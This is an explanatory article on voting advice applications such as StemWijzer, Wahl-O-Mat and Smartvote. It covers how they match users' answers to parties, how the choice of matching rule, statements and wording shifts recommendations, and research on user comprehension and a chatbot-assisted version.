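# Voting advice applications and what they teach about machines that match stated values to choices

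## How a voting advice application works

A voting advice application (VAA) is an online tool that ranks parties or candidates by how closely their policy positions fit the user's answers. The user agrees or disagrees with a list of statements, each making a single policy claim, such as "The state should provide stronger financial support to the unemployed". The parties respond to the same statements. The tool then uses a formula to compare the user's answers with each party's and lists the parties from closest to furthest, with the user's top match first.

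Such tools are now a routine part of election campaigns in much of Europe and have spread well beyond it. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a census in September 2025 found more than 80 countries that had had at least one. The same research network had counted 43 in 2016.

### From a school booklet to millions of users

The first VAA was StemWijzer, a Dutch teaching aid consisting of a booklet of 60 statements and a diskette. A civic education foundation, a documentation centre for Dutch political parties and the University of Twente published it in 1989. (*Stem* is Dutch for "vote", and *wijzer* means both "pointer" and "wiser".) *Zin en onzin over de Stemwijzer 2002*, by StemWijzer's makers Schuszler, de Graaf and Lucardie, says the booklet assumed that all parties fit on one line, with the Socialist Party at 0 and the SGP, a strict Protestant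 party, at 50. Each statement carried a number of points on that line, and readers averaged the points for the statements they agreed with to arrive at a party. Schools took the booklet in bulk, but only about 50 people bought the diskette.

A more advanced computer version followed in 1994 and sold a few thousand copies on diskette. In 1998 StemWijzer went online, where 6,500 voters used it. The editions for the 2002 and 2003 elections each gave advice more than two million times. ProDemos, the publicly funded organisation for civic education that now runs the tool, counted 9.1 million completions before the 2023 election and just over 8 million for the early election of October 2025, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026).

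Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) took over the idea under a licence from the Dutch in 2002 and built Wahl-O-Mat, according to bpb's *VoteMatch Europe*. Wahl-O-Mat is the most heavily used of the well-known tools. It was used 26 million times in less than three weeks before the federal election of February 2025, up from 21.3 million in 2021, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025). The edition for the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, which has about two million inhabitants, passed one million uses in September 2026, roughly double the number ten years before.

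Switzerland has had Smartvote since 2003. Unlike the Dutch and German tools, it compares voters with individual candidates. *Voting Advice Applications* (Ladner and Pianzola, 2015) reports that it issued 255,000 recommendations in the first year and 1.2 million by 2011. In Flanders, a VAA ran on television and the internet and reached almost one in four voters in 2007. The Netherlands has a second large tool, Kieskompas, whose makers also build versions for elections abroad. Vote Compass, from Vox Pop Labs, has run in Canada, the United States, Australia and several other countries.

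These totals count uses, so a person who fills in the questionnaire three times to see what changes is counted three times. Surveys are a better guide to how many voters take part. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2026), in *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications?*, gathered survey data from 48 national elections in 15 democracies between 2003 and 2024 and found that use had risen steadily in most of the countries. Early users were typically young, male, well educated and interested in politics, though Ladner and Pianzola already saw signs of a more balanced group of users in 2015.

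### From statements to a ranking

Editors begin a VAA by choosing a few dozen statements from hundreds of pages of party manifestos. For the 2002 and 2003 editions of StemWijzer, the three editors started with about a hundred statements, discussed them with a wider circle, and sent a shortlist of about fifty to the parties. They then kept only the statements that at least one party supported and at least one opposed, and checked that each pair of parties still differed enough for the tool to tell them apart. This left between 25 and 30 statements.

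The 2025 edition of StemWijzer had 30 statements, including proposals to make it easier to build homes on farmland, make illegal residence a crime and abolish the tax deduction for mortgage interest. In *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025), ProDemos stressed that people make and check the tool from beginning to end, without AI. Wahl-O-Mat used 38 statements for that year's federal election. Ladner and Pianzola put the usual range for voting advice applications at 30 to about 75.

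Next the tool needs the parties' positions. The StemWijzer editors decided from the start to ask the parties themselves, to avoid arguing over what a manifesto passage means. Wahl-O-Mat also asks the parties, and publishes their reasons alongside their answers. For some other tools, a team of experts determines the parties' positions from manifestos and media coverage. On Smartvote, each candidate fills in the questionnaire.

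The user then responds to the statements. Some tools let users only agree or disagree, others add a neutral option, and many use a five-step scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Users can usually skip a statement as well. StemWijzer now offers "agree", "disagree" and "no opinion", according to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*. In 2003 it also offered "neutral", which counted as a position that the formula compared with the party's, whereas "no opinion" removed the statement from the calculation.

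Many tools let the user say which statements matter most. The tool then gives each statement a weight, a number for how much it counts in the match. In StemWijzer's simple version, users tick statements as "extra important" and those count double, according to ProDemos' *StemWijzer ruim 2,3 miljoen keer ingevuld* (2024).

The formula then produces one number per party or candidate, and the result page ranks them by that number, often with percentages. Many pages add a political map, which reduces all the answers to a position on two or a few dimensions such as left versus right, or a spider-web graph with one spoke for each policy field. Users can often go back to their answers. On Wahl-O-Mat, for example, they can change answers and weights after seeing the result and compare parties statement by statement.

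The user sees a list with one party on top, but the organisations that run these tools disagree on what the ranking is. Smartvote calls it a voting recommendation. The bpb denies that Wahl-O-Mat gives one, and its *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen* (2026) offers the result as a first orientation. The StemWijzer editors were similarly cautious in 2003. Their explanatory note told users that the party at the top suits them "best", and they deliberately put the word in quotation marks to soften the advice.

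### The assumption underneath

A ranking by closeness is useful as advice only if closeness is a good reason to choose a party. The theory behind this is proximity voting, which holds that voters choose the party or candidate closest to them on policy. Ladner and Pianzola trace it to 1957 work by the economist Anthony Downs.

If representatives are there to carry the public's policy views into parliament, then voters have good reason to choose those who share their views. A voting advice application (VAA) can rest on this claim about how people ought to vote even where people don't vote that way. A voter who has chosen by habit may be exactly the person with something to learn from the result.

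At least one study has tested the second claim directly. In 1994 StemWijzer's makers had a polling firm ask its panel members how they intended to vote, then put that year's statements to them. The panel members did not know where the statements came from and received no advice. For 27% of them, the top match would have been the party they intended to vote for, compared with about one in eight if the match had been a blind guess among the eight parties. When the researchers sorted the parties into four blocks (the left, the small Christian parties, the Christian Democrats and the liberal VVD), the figure rose to 50%. Closeness on policy does predict the vote, then, but on those statements it usually missed the exact party. Matches were much more common among people with more interest in politics.

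It is hard to say how much of the gap to blame on the theory. The thirty or so statements may have been the wrong ones, or voters may have misjudged where their party stood. Voters may also have cared about things that no policy statement covers, which critics of proximity voting emphasize. In 2002 the same firm asked StemWijzer's users about the advice they received, and 33% said it matched their preference while another 45% said it was close. That looks better, but these users had chosen to use the tool and already knew its answer.

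### Three rules for closeness

Even if the voter does want the nearest party, the tool still needs a definition of "nearest". Three basic rules are common.

The agreement count gives a party one point for each statement that the party and the user answered the same way. The party with the most points ranks first.

City-block distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the user's answers (v₁, v₂, …) and the party's (p₁, p₂, …), or |v₁ − p₁| + |v₂ − p₂| + …. The party with the smallest total is the best match. The name comes from walking through a city grid, where one has to follow the streets instead of cutting across blocks. In StemWijzer's scoring, for example, as its makers described it in 2003, matching answers add nothing to the distance, agreement against disagreement adds two points, and neutral against either adds one. Over thirty statements, the total can range from 0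 to 60, before any doubling.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the voter and a party, √((v₁ − p₁)² + (v₂ − p₂)² + …), and the party with the smallest distance again ranks first. Because the differences are squared, a few large disagreements add more to the distance than many small ones with the same total. Taking the square root doesn't change the order of the parties, so the squared distance gives the same ranking.

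When every answer is a plain yes or no, the three rules give the same ranking, because every disagreement is then the same size and all that remains is to count them. On a graded scale they can part ways. Take a voter and three parties who answer five statements on a scale from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree):

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Statement 5 |
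|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | +2 | +2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Party A | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Party B | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Party C | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Party A gives the voter's exact answer three times and takes the opposite extreme twice, so its differences are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4. Party B is at or near the voter's position on four statements and far from it on one, with differences of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 1. Party C never gives the voter's exact answer but is always fairly close, with differences of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Applying the rules to these differences gives the following scores.

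| | Agreement count (most wins) | City-block distance (least wins) | Squared Euclidean distance (least wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | **3** | 8 | 32 |
| Party B | 2 | **5** | 11 |
| Party C | 0 | 6 | **8** |

Each party is the top match under one rule. Nothing about the voter or the parties has changed between the columns.

The rules give different results because they treat the size of a disagreement differently. The agreement count ignores size, so party A's two outright disagreements lower its score no more than two near misses would, and party C's near misses add nothing to its score. City-block distance adds the same amount for every step. Under the Euclidean rule, a gap of three steps adds nine times as much as a gap of one, so statement 4 alone accounts for 9 of party B's 11 points. Without that statement, party B would be closer to the user than party C, with 2 points to party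 C's 7.

Percentages can hide all this. EU&I, a VAA for European elections, tells its users that it codes its five answers as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, subtracts the distance between voter and party on each statement from 100, and averages the results. On this scale, party C lies 25 points from the voter on four statements and 50 on the fifth, an average of 30, so EU&I would show a match of 70%. A reader could easily take that to mean that the party agrees with the voter on seven statements out of ten, even though it never gave the same answer as the voter. Smartvote warns against the same misreading in its *Frequently asked questions*, also using 70% as the example.

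The people who run these tools have not settled on one rule. Smartvote used Euclidean distance until 2025 and has since switched to city-block distance, according to its *Voting recommendation*. The five-statement example is contrived, but *The design effects of voting advice applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) found, using the answers of real StemWijzer users, that the advice depends strongly on how the tool models closeness. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) calculates from Smartvote data that changing the settings, including the matching rule, can alter how often the tool recommends a given party by as much as 105%.

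The voter in the table has answered every question clearly and consistently, but the answers alone don't determine which party matches best. That also depends on how many small disagreements count as much as one complete disagreement. In a VAA, the makers decide this and can publish the formula. StemWijzer's editors thought it very important that everyone could see how the advice came about. Any machine that recommends a choice based on a person's stated values has to make the same trade-off somewhere, which raises the questions of who decides how to make it and whether the person can find out what was decided.

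## Choosing the statements

In the earlier five-statement example, removing statement 4 changes the Euclidean winner from party C to party B. Removing statement 5 instead keeps party C first under Euclidean distance but produces a three-way tie under city-block distance, with 4 points each. Users of a real tool never see the statements its editors left out, and the editors could have written an unlimited number of them.

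### From a long list to thirty

Builders still start with far more statements than they need and then cut, much as the StemWijzer editors did in 2002 and 2003. For the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, an editor also asks the parties at a workshop which topics belong in the tool, according to ProDemos' *Ga voor opkomst, ga voor StemWijzer!* (2025). The parties then answer 60 to 70 statements before the final cut. This custom version costs a municipality at least €11,250. The free version uses a standard list for rural, urban or big-city municipalities, with a few local statements added.

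According to *In use millions of times*, by Wahl-O-Mat's design firm 3pc, young and first-time voters draft 80 to 100 statements for the tool with the help of experts and later reduce them to 38. The makers of De Stemtest, a Belgian VAA, began with almost 1,000 proposed statements, with some overlap, from manifestos, the news, newsrooms and 33 outside experts, as Walgrave, Rihoux and Nuytemans (2024) told the parties in *De stellingselectie voor De Stemtest 2024*. They sent the parties 348 of these, for use in twelve versions of the test, and then dropped 62 on which the parties did not differ.

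*Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) lists the criteria that builders usually apply. Statements should deal with important political topics, cover many issues, and distinguish the parties. Some builders also let parties veto statements or negotiate over their wording.

Statements should separate the parties because a statement that every party answers the same way adds the same amount to every party's distance from the user and leaves the ranking unchanged. De Stemtest is an exception, because it gives each statement a different weight for each party. StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions* likewise says that where the parties agree, it hardly matters which one a person votes for. But the rule gives users no way to object to something that all the parties support, and it makes the parties look further apart than they are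 across the whole range of policy. StemWijzer also tends to leave out topics that the manifestos rarely mention, because its makers do not see it as their job to put new issues on the agenda.

### Whether the statements follow the rules

In *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave checked how well builders follow their own criteria. They coded 954 statements from 26 tools in nine countries, all made for national elections between 2002 and 2012.

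The builders did well on variety, since every tool spread its statements over many of the 18 topics in the coding scheme. They did worse on relevance, if the space parties give a topic in their manifestos is a fair measure of its relevance. Across the 13 topics the researchers could compare, a topic's share of the manifestos did not predict its share of the statements (correlation −0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero). The economy took up 23% of the manifestos but only 4% of the statements.

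That gap comes partly from how the categories are divided. Government finances, social security and work are counted separately from the economy, and together the four categories make up 46% of the manifestos and 37% of the statements. But the two criteria do conflict, as Van Camp and colleagues point out. A tool with about thirty statements can't cover every topic and also give the dominant one as much space as it has in the campaign.

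Of all the statements, 93% separated at least one party from the rest, but this is an easy test to pass. A fifth of the statements that passed set a single party against all the others, and in about a quarter of those cases the party had 5% of the electorate or less. Such a statement helps the tool identify one small party's supporters but doesn't help anyone else choose. Statements that each separate the parties may also fail to separate them on every topic. Varadzinová (2014), in *Designing a VAA*, cites an Austrian tool from 2008 in which all parties but one had identical positions on immigration. Smartvote separated the parties on that topic, but it needed 11 questions to do so.

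The coders also found faults that survey textbooks warn against. About 17% of the statements were double-barrelled, meaning they combined two questions or included an argument. One Smartvote question from 2011 covered legalising both the consumption and the possession of soft and hard drugs. Another 19% proposed more or less of something without giving a point of comparison. A person who disagrees that repeat offenders should get heavier sentences may be content with the present ones or may want lighter ones. The formula can therefore count a voter and a party as agreeing because they gave the same answer, even though they want different things.

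StemWijzer's makers replied to earlier criticism of this kind that their tool is meant to educate and that they don't claim it is scientific. Van Camp and colleagues answer that a tool used by millions of people just before an election needs rigorous methods whatever its purpose. This seems right, since a mistake in the match is the same whether the tool is meant as education or as science.

### Why no choice is neutral

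A set of statements could satisfy every rule and still favour some parties. Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when it has a strong reputation on it and its stance is popular. Reputation doesn't affect the result of a matching formula, but popularity does, because each statement on which most voters share a party's position brings that party closer to most users. An editor who replaces a statement on immigration with one on pensions therefore helps some parties and hurts others, perhaps without meaning to.

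For a user with an opinion, a statement leaves the ranking unchanged only if all the parties answer it the same way, and builders discard such statements. Every statement they keep therefore helps some parties more than others. At best, these advantages cancel out over the whole set, which Walgrave and colleagues consider very unlikely. Wording can also favour a party, as can near-duplicates, which count one opinion twice. An editor could use all of this to favour a party deliberately, but the bias arises even without that intention.

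### Half a million tests from fifty statements

To find out how large the tilt can be, Walgrave and colleagues used material from the 2007 edition of what is now De Stemtest. Political scientists from four Belgian universities had drawn up a shortlist of 50 statements for it, on subjects such as a smoking ban in bars and cafés, adoption by gay couples and higher taxes on high pensions. The list met all the usual criteria. It had more statements on more important issues, the political scientists had tested it on students, and the parties had accepted and answered the statements. In April 2007 a polling firm put all 50 to a random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians.

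The real tool used 36 statements. There are more than 937 billion ways to pick 36 statements from 50, so the researchers drew 500,000 sets at random. For each set, they found the top match for each of the 1,000 respondents and recorded the share of respondents matched to each party. The opinions of the voters and the parties were the same every time.

The share of respondents who got a given party as their top match varied widely with the set of statements. The Christian Democrat list was the top match for 5% of respondents with its least favourable set and 32% with its most favourable. The liberals ranged from 0.3% to 23%, and the far-right Vlaams Belang from 4% to 26%. For a party to go from 5% to 32%, at least 27 in every hundred respondents must get a different top match.

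The next table gives each party's average share and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the shares spread around that average. The weighted columns come from a second round of simulations with the same 500,000 sets, in which a statement counted for more with parties that gave its topic more space in their manifestos.

| Party list | Average share, unweighted (%) | Standard deviation, unweighted | Average share, weighted (%) | Standard deviation, weighted | Votes in 2007 (%) |
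|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groen! (greens) | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| CD&V–N-VA (Christian Democrats) | 16.0 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 29.6 |
| SP.A–Spirit (socialists) | 39.2 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 3.7 | 19.0 |
| VLD–Vivant (liberals) | 6.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| Average | 15.7 | 4.3 | 14.0 | 5.5 | |

The extremes are rare. For most parties the unweighted shares follow a bell curve, so about 95% of the sets produce a share within two standard deviations of the party's average. For the Christian Democrats, that range is roughly 8% to 24%, which is still a threefold difference and would be hard to accept for a large party.

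The simulation may also understate the problem. Any two sets of 36 drawn from the same 50 statements share at least 22 statements, and 26 on average. Two teams of editors working separately would choose far fewer statements in common.

Weighting by manifesto widened the average spread from 4.3 to 5.5 points. Walgrave and colleagues expected this, because adding or removing a heavily weighted statement changes a party's score more. But most of the increase comes from the liberals, whose standard deviation more than doubled. Without them, the average rises only from 4.35 to 4.75. The spread for the greens narrowed. The evidence that weighting increases the effect of selection is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

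Walgrave and colleagues acknowledge that all their results come from one set of 50 statements, and that they can't rule out entirely different results with another set. They think a very different spread is unlikely because the builders chose these 50 carefully and by the usual criteria.

They make no such case for the averages. The socialists were the top match for 39% of respondents on average, more than twice their share of the vote, and the real tool's selection gave them a similar lead. Walgrave and colleagues conclude that a batch of statements can have a built-in tendency to favour certain parties, and that another batch may favour others. If so, much of the tilt arises when the editors draw up the short list, and choosing carefully from that list can't remove it. But many Flemish voters may have agreed with the socialists on policy and voted for another party for other reasons, and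 the simulation can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Swings between real tools

Walgrave and colleagues also report Dutch figures from the same period, which suggest that real tools are about as unstable. The political scientist Philip Van Praag compared the advice that StemWijzer gave at three elections. The Christian Democrats received 11% of the advice in 2002, barely 3% in 2003, less than a year later, and 15% in 2006. The Socialist Party went from 12% to 8% to 15%, and Labour's share varied between 10% and 17%. Walgrave and colleagues doubt that Dutch voters and parties could have changed so much in four years, and attribute the swings to the statements.

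In 2006 Jan Kleinnijenhuis and André Krouwel compared StemWijzer with Kieskompas on the same sample of citizens. StemWijzer advised 28% of them to vote for the Socialist Party, and Kieskompas 12%. The figures were 13% and 21% for the Christian Democrats, and 9% and 17% for the smaller Christian Union. Only 43% of the people who used both tools got identical advice.

These results cannot all be attributed to the choice of statements. Van Praag reports that the Socialist Party received 15% of StemWijzer's advice in 2006, while Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel report 28%. The most likely explanation is that they counted different people. If so, changes in who used StemWijzer could also explain some of the swings between elections. Kieskompas had 36 statements to StemWijzer's 30, offered five levels of agreement instead of three answers, and derived the parties' positions from their manifestos. The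 43% reflects all these differences. The Belgian simulation is better evidence about the effect of selecting statements because only the statements changed.

### Which benchmark is fair

To judge whether a set of statements favours a party, we need some idea of how many matches the party should get. There is no reason to expect a comparison of policy positions to reproduce the election result, because people also vote on leaders, habit and a party's chances of governing. In the Belgian simulation, no party's average came close to its actual vote. Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel did, however, judge matching rules by how closely the advice resembled real votes.

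Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, instead used an ideological benchmark, proximity voting on a single left-right line. They found that the advice of the same Belgian tool resembled this model on the whole. With more left-right statements, the tool matched more left-wing voters to left-wing parties and more right-wing voters to right-wing parties. It also gave an advantage to parties near the ends of the line.

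Extreme parties might gain because the tool counts agreement statement by statement. Take a voter who picks the left-wing answer on seven statements out of ten. A party that always picks the left-wing answer agrees with this voter seven times. A moderate party that also picks the left-wing answer seven times agrees only 5.8 times on average if its three exceptions are unrelated to the voter's. The tool then ranks the moderate party lower, even though it is closer to the voter on the left-right line. The moderate party ranks higher only if it tends to depart from the left on the same statements as the voter.

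Lefevere and Walgrave also found that parties do worse when a tool includes more statements on the issues that are salient for them. This fits poorly with the theory of issue ownership, which had led Walgrave and colleagues to expect in 2009 that parties would benefit from statements on their own issues. Perhaps a party that campaigns hard on an issue often goes further on specific measures than most voters want, even if they generally trust it on the issue. Whatever the reason, an editor can't assume that adding statements on a party's favourite subject helps that party.

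The left-right benchmark is fairer to some voters than to others. In *How Issue Salience Pushes Voters to the Left or to the Right*, Walgrave, van Erkel and colleagues describe parties in western Europe as lined up largely on one dimension, while voters' preferences need two, economic and cultural. A considerable part of the electorate is left-wing on one and right-wing on the other. If a voter wants higher benefits and less immigration, a single left-right scale averages these two strong views into a position near the middle and matches the voter with a centrist party that may share neither. Such voters probably have the most to gain from an issue-by-issue comparison, but the benchmark would count the resulting match as an error. The benchmark can show which way a change in the statements pushes the results, but it can't settle which party should have been a given voter's top match.

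### Testing a draft before launch

Builders can make results depend less on which statements they choose by asking more questions. Varadzinová recommends several questions on each key policy area, and notes that a Czech tool offers both a short and a long version. StemWijzer offers a "shootout" of three to five extra statements when the leading parties are less than 5% apart, and De Stemtest prepared five extra statements for every possible pair of parties. A shootout helps with near ties, but it leaves out a party that ranks sixth because of the first thirty statements.

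An adaptive questionnaire chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of mathematical work on democratic procedures, such designs trade off how much information they ask for against how accurate the recommendation is. They can skip questions that would not change the user's recommendation. Whoever writes the pool of questions still decides which political disagreements can enter the calculation.

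Varadzinová also suggests testing the statements on voters before launch and removing those that give some parties an advantage. The makers of De Stemtest did something like this in 2024. Between early February and early March, a polling firm put 235 statements to six samples of about 900 people each, 5,174 in all, chosen to be as representative as possible in age, sex and education. The makers then used their own software to search for the best combination of statements for each version of the test. For the federal version for Flanders, they needed 35 statements from an initial 75, and 19 of the initial 75 had already failed to separate the parties.

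The software evaluated whole sets of statements instead of single ones. A good set needed about as many left-leaning statements as right-leaning ones. Across all twelve versions, 39% of the final statements leaned left, 38% leaned right, and the rest leaned neither way. Each policy area had a minimum and a maximum number of statements. As a last criterion, the makers looked for the set that placed as many respondents as possible close to the party they planned to vote for, while keeping the success rate as equal as possible between the parties' supporters.

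The makers tried many millions of combinations in this last step, but in every version and with every combination, most of each party's intended voters still got a different party as their top match. Walgrave, Rihoux and Nuytemans attribute this to the many reasons people have for their vote, of which views on concrete policies are only a small part. About 30% of respondents would not name a party, so the makers could not use their answers at this stage, and the Brussels and European versions had no survey at all.

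The first half of the last criterion, equal success rates, guards against a set of statements that serves one party's supporters much worse than another's, the kind of bias the 2007 simulation exposed. The second half, maximising the number of people who get their intended party, is harder to defend. *Ideology, Salience, and Complexity* (Walgrave and Lefevere, 2013) argues that voters disagree with their own parties on policy because they lack information about where the parties stand. If that is correct, some of the mismatches are what a VAA exists to reveal, and choosing statements to eliminate them leaves those voters no better informed. The makers of De Stemtest limited this risk by considering voting intentions only after they had applied their other criteria.

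## Wording the statements and helping users understand them

After the editors of a VAA choose a statement's topic, they have to word it. "The most polluting cars should be banned from the city centre" and "The most polluting cars should be allowed in the city centre" concern the same policy, so anyone who agrees with the first ought to disagree with the second. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people don't reliably do this. In a 1941 experiment, Rugg asked half of a sample whether public speeches against democracy should be forbidden, and 54% said yes. When he asked the other half whether such speeches should be allowed, 75% said no.

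The usual explanation is that negative words carry more weight than positive ones. "Forbid" sounds harsh, so people hesitate to agree with it, while saying no to "allow" feels milder. VAA users might be less prone to this effect than survey respondents, since they choose to use the tool and want a result that fits them.

### Ban or allow

Researchers tested this in a working VAA before the Utrecht municipal elections of March 2014. Kieskompas put five versions of its Utrecht tool online and randomly assigned visitors to them. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016) analysed the answers of 31,112 users of four of these versions in *Positive vs. Negative*. Across the four versions, 16 of the 30 statements appeared in both a positive and a negative wording. Six of these pairs used opposite verbs, such as "ban" and "allow", and in the other ten the negative wording added "not" or "no". All the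 parties had to approve the wordings as equivalent.

Users answered on a five-step scale, which the researchers coded so that a higher score meant a more favourable view of the subject, such as polluting cars in the centre. When the two wordings used opposite verbs, the average score was 3.03 for the positive wording and 3.08 for the negative one, a difference equivalent to one user in twenty moving up one step. When the negative wording used "not" or "no" instead, the averages were 2.98 and 3.00. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation between statements gives small effect sizes of 0.13 and 0.05.

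The effect was larger for people with little education and little interest in politics. Holleman and colleagues combined education and political interest into a five-level index of political sophistication. At the lowest level, the effect size for opposite verbs was 0.39, or about 0.15 of a step, as if one user in seven had moved one step. At the highest level, the effect size was 0.06. The wording therefore has the largest effect on the users who probably need the advice most.

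The effect of wording may also vary between statements, but the researchers' estimate is weak evidence of how much. They put the effect between −0.59 and +0.69 of a step for 80% of statements with opposite verbs, which would make it large for some statements and reverse it for others. They calculated this range from how much the average answers differ between statements, and those differ anyway because some proposals are more popular than others.

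None of this shows how many users would get a different top match. Holleman and colleagues did not measure that, and they explain that giving real voters a version with only negative or only positive statements would be unethical. Under city-block distance, moving one answer by one step changes each party's distance by one point, so the gap between two parties' distances changes by two points at most. One such shift can change the top match only if the leading parties are within two points of each other. Shifts on several statements could add up if they all favoured the same party, or they could cancel out. A negative wording distorts the match less if it moves the parties' recorded positions in the same way as the users' answers.

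### One or two words above the statement

The Utrecht experiment also varied the header above 17 of the statements. For example, the same statement on raising parking charges appeared under either "Nature and environment", a theme that voters associate with the left, or "Mobility", which the researchers classed as right-wing. Van de Pol reported in *Voting wiser* (2016) that users' answers were on average 0.01 of a step further to the right under a right-wing header. The difference was statistically significant for five of the 17 statements, and for one of those five, answers were further to the left under the right-wing header. The largest difference was 0.085 of a step, for a statement on spending extra money to help children who are behind in language. More people agreed with it under "Culture and education" than under "Finances".

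*Issue framing in online voting advice applications* (Kamoen, van de Pol and colleagues, 2019) later added the fifth version of the tool, which had no headers, to the analysis. Across 27,404 users, only the less sophisticated ones gave more left-wing answers when statements had a header of either kind than when they had none. The researchers had predicted that right-wing headers would push answers to the right. Users seemed to notice the headers, since they spent about half a second longer on each statement that had one.

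This study didn't measure changes in the top match either. The researchers gave each version a similar number of left-wing and right-wing headers so that any effects on the advice would roughly cancel out. Van de Pol argues that if a word or two above a statement can change people's answers, the framing in the statement itself must have larger effects, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the experiment.

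### What users don't understand

These experiments assume that users understand the statement and react to its tone. Often they don't understand it. Before the same 2014 elections, researchers asked 60 people to fill in a VAA while saying their thoughts out loud. As Holleman and Kamoen report in *Stemadvies via het Internet* (2017), the participants voiced a problem of comprehension in about one case in five, counting each person's response to each statement as one case. The researchers sorted the 375 problems by type:

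| Problem | Share of all problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Too little background knowledge | 35.7 |
| Unknown concept or jargon | 21.9 |
| Unknown place | 17.6 |
| Vague wording | 10.1 |
| Negation | 2.7 |
| Two questions in one | 1.6 |
| Other or unclear | 10.4 |

The unknown concepts were often the names of local taxes, such as the waste levy. The unknown places included the Rijnenburg polder, where the city was considering building homes. People who lacked background knowledge understood the words but not the situation. If a statement proposed raising a budget, for example, they wanted to know its current size.

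Double-barrelled statements caused only six of the 375 problems, although Van Camp and colleagues found them common in national tools. The low count doesn't show that they are harmless, because a person who reads two questions as one may answer without noticing anything odd, and thinking aloud reveals only the confusion that people are aware of. The many problems with places are probably specific to local elections.

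Users looked up what they didn't know in 26 of 1,800 cases, although the researchers had expected those who wanted good advice to do so. The next table shows what users answered when they didn't look anything up.

| Answer | No problem voiced (%) | Problem voiced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 88.4 | 44.0 |
| Neutral | 10.0 | 33.2 |
| No opinion | 1.7 | 22.7 |

People who took a side despite a problem understanding the statement often guessed at its meaning first. One participant wondered whether social work was the same as volunteering, decided it probably was, and answered on that basis.

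The researchers coded all 1,020 statements in the 34 municipal versions of Kieskompas from 2014, to see whether the pattern held beyond 60 people. On average, 18% of answers were neutral and 2% were "no opinion". Naming a specific place raised the neutral share by 4.7 percentage points and the "no opinion" share by 2.9. Tax names and municipal jargon raised only the "no opinion" share, by about half a point. Vague quantities, as in "the budget must go up", raised only the neutral share, by 3.5 points. Holleman and Kamoen conclude that users tend to choose "no opinion" when they don't know what a word means, and "neutral" when they know what the statement is about but not enough to take a side.

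### Why a confused "neutral" still counts

Confused users who pick "neutral" instead of "no opinion" can distort their match, because the formula skips "no opinion" answers but compares "neutral" ones with the parties' answers.

A user who doesn't understand a statement may answer "neutral" even though they would agree with it if they understood it. In StemWijzer's 2003 scoring, "agree" would have put this user 0 points from the parties in favour, 1 point from a neutral party and 2 points from the parties against. With "neutral", the distances become 1, 0 and 1. The parties in favour lose their lead over the parties against, and the neutral party is now closest, although the user doesn't share its view. If the user had skipped the statement, the ranking would have depended only on their other answers.

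The formula scores a neutral answer the same way whether the user is torn between two sides or has never heard of the waste levy. In the think-aloud study, 120 of the 262 neutral answers (46%) came with a comprehension problem, or two per person in a questionnaire of about thirty statements. Each person also took a side on between two and three statements they hadn't fully understood, and the formula counts those answers in full too.

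Better labels might help, but StemWijzer's "skip this question" label led some users to wrongly expect the statement to come back later.

### Reading the result

Users can also misread the advice. Before the 2015 provincial elections, Holleman and Kamoen had 76 people think aloud while filling in a VAA and looking at the result. Of the 39 who used StemWijzer, which showed a ranked list of parties, 36 understood the result. Of the 37 who used Kieskompas, which placed them on a political map, only 23 did. Some couldn't find themselves on the map. The explanation mentioned a red circle for the user's position, but the map also had a grey one.

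Both tools let users leave out statements and recalculate, or compare their answers with a party's, but many people never noticed these options. On Kieskompas, 62% did recalculate, but some missed that this had moved the parties on the map. The makers of VAAs want the result to prompt further reading and thought, but many of these users stopped at the result.

### Adding a chatbot

If users rarely look anything up, the tool can give them the information itself. StemWijzer already has clickable explanations of difficult terms, background on each statement and the parties' reasons. A conversational VAA provides such information through a chatbot next to the statement. The user still answers the same statements and the same fixed formula still computes the match, whereas a general chatbot might pick a party itself.

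*In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports a test of a VAA chatbot for the Dutch parliamentary election of 2023. The chatbot had three buttons for each statement. One explained a key term, one described the current situation, and one gave up to three arguments for and three against. Users could also type questions. A trained model classified each question and picked a reply that the researchers had written in advance. Kamoen and colleagues knew of no conversational VAA that had run in a real election.

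Their first experiment was in a laboratory with 93 students. Half used a copy of StemWijzer without its explanations, and the other half used the same copy with the chatbot. The students with the chatbot clicked at least one button for 45% of the statements. They asked most often for arguments (33%), then for the current situation (24%), and rarely for the meaning of a term (5%). Neutral and skipped answers fell from 18.8% to 13.6%.

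For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 144 people in places such as hairdressers, tattoo shops and municipal buildings. These users asked for information on about 24% of the statements. The less sophisticated half asked more often for the meaning of terms, while the more sophisticated half asked more often for arguments. Neutral and skipped answers fell again, by about four percentage points, but this time the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

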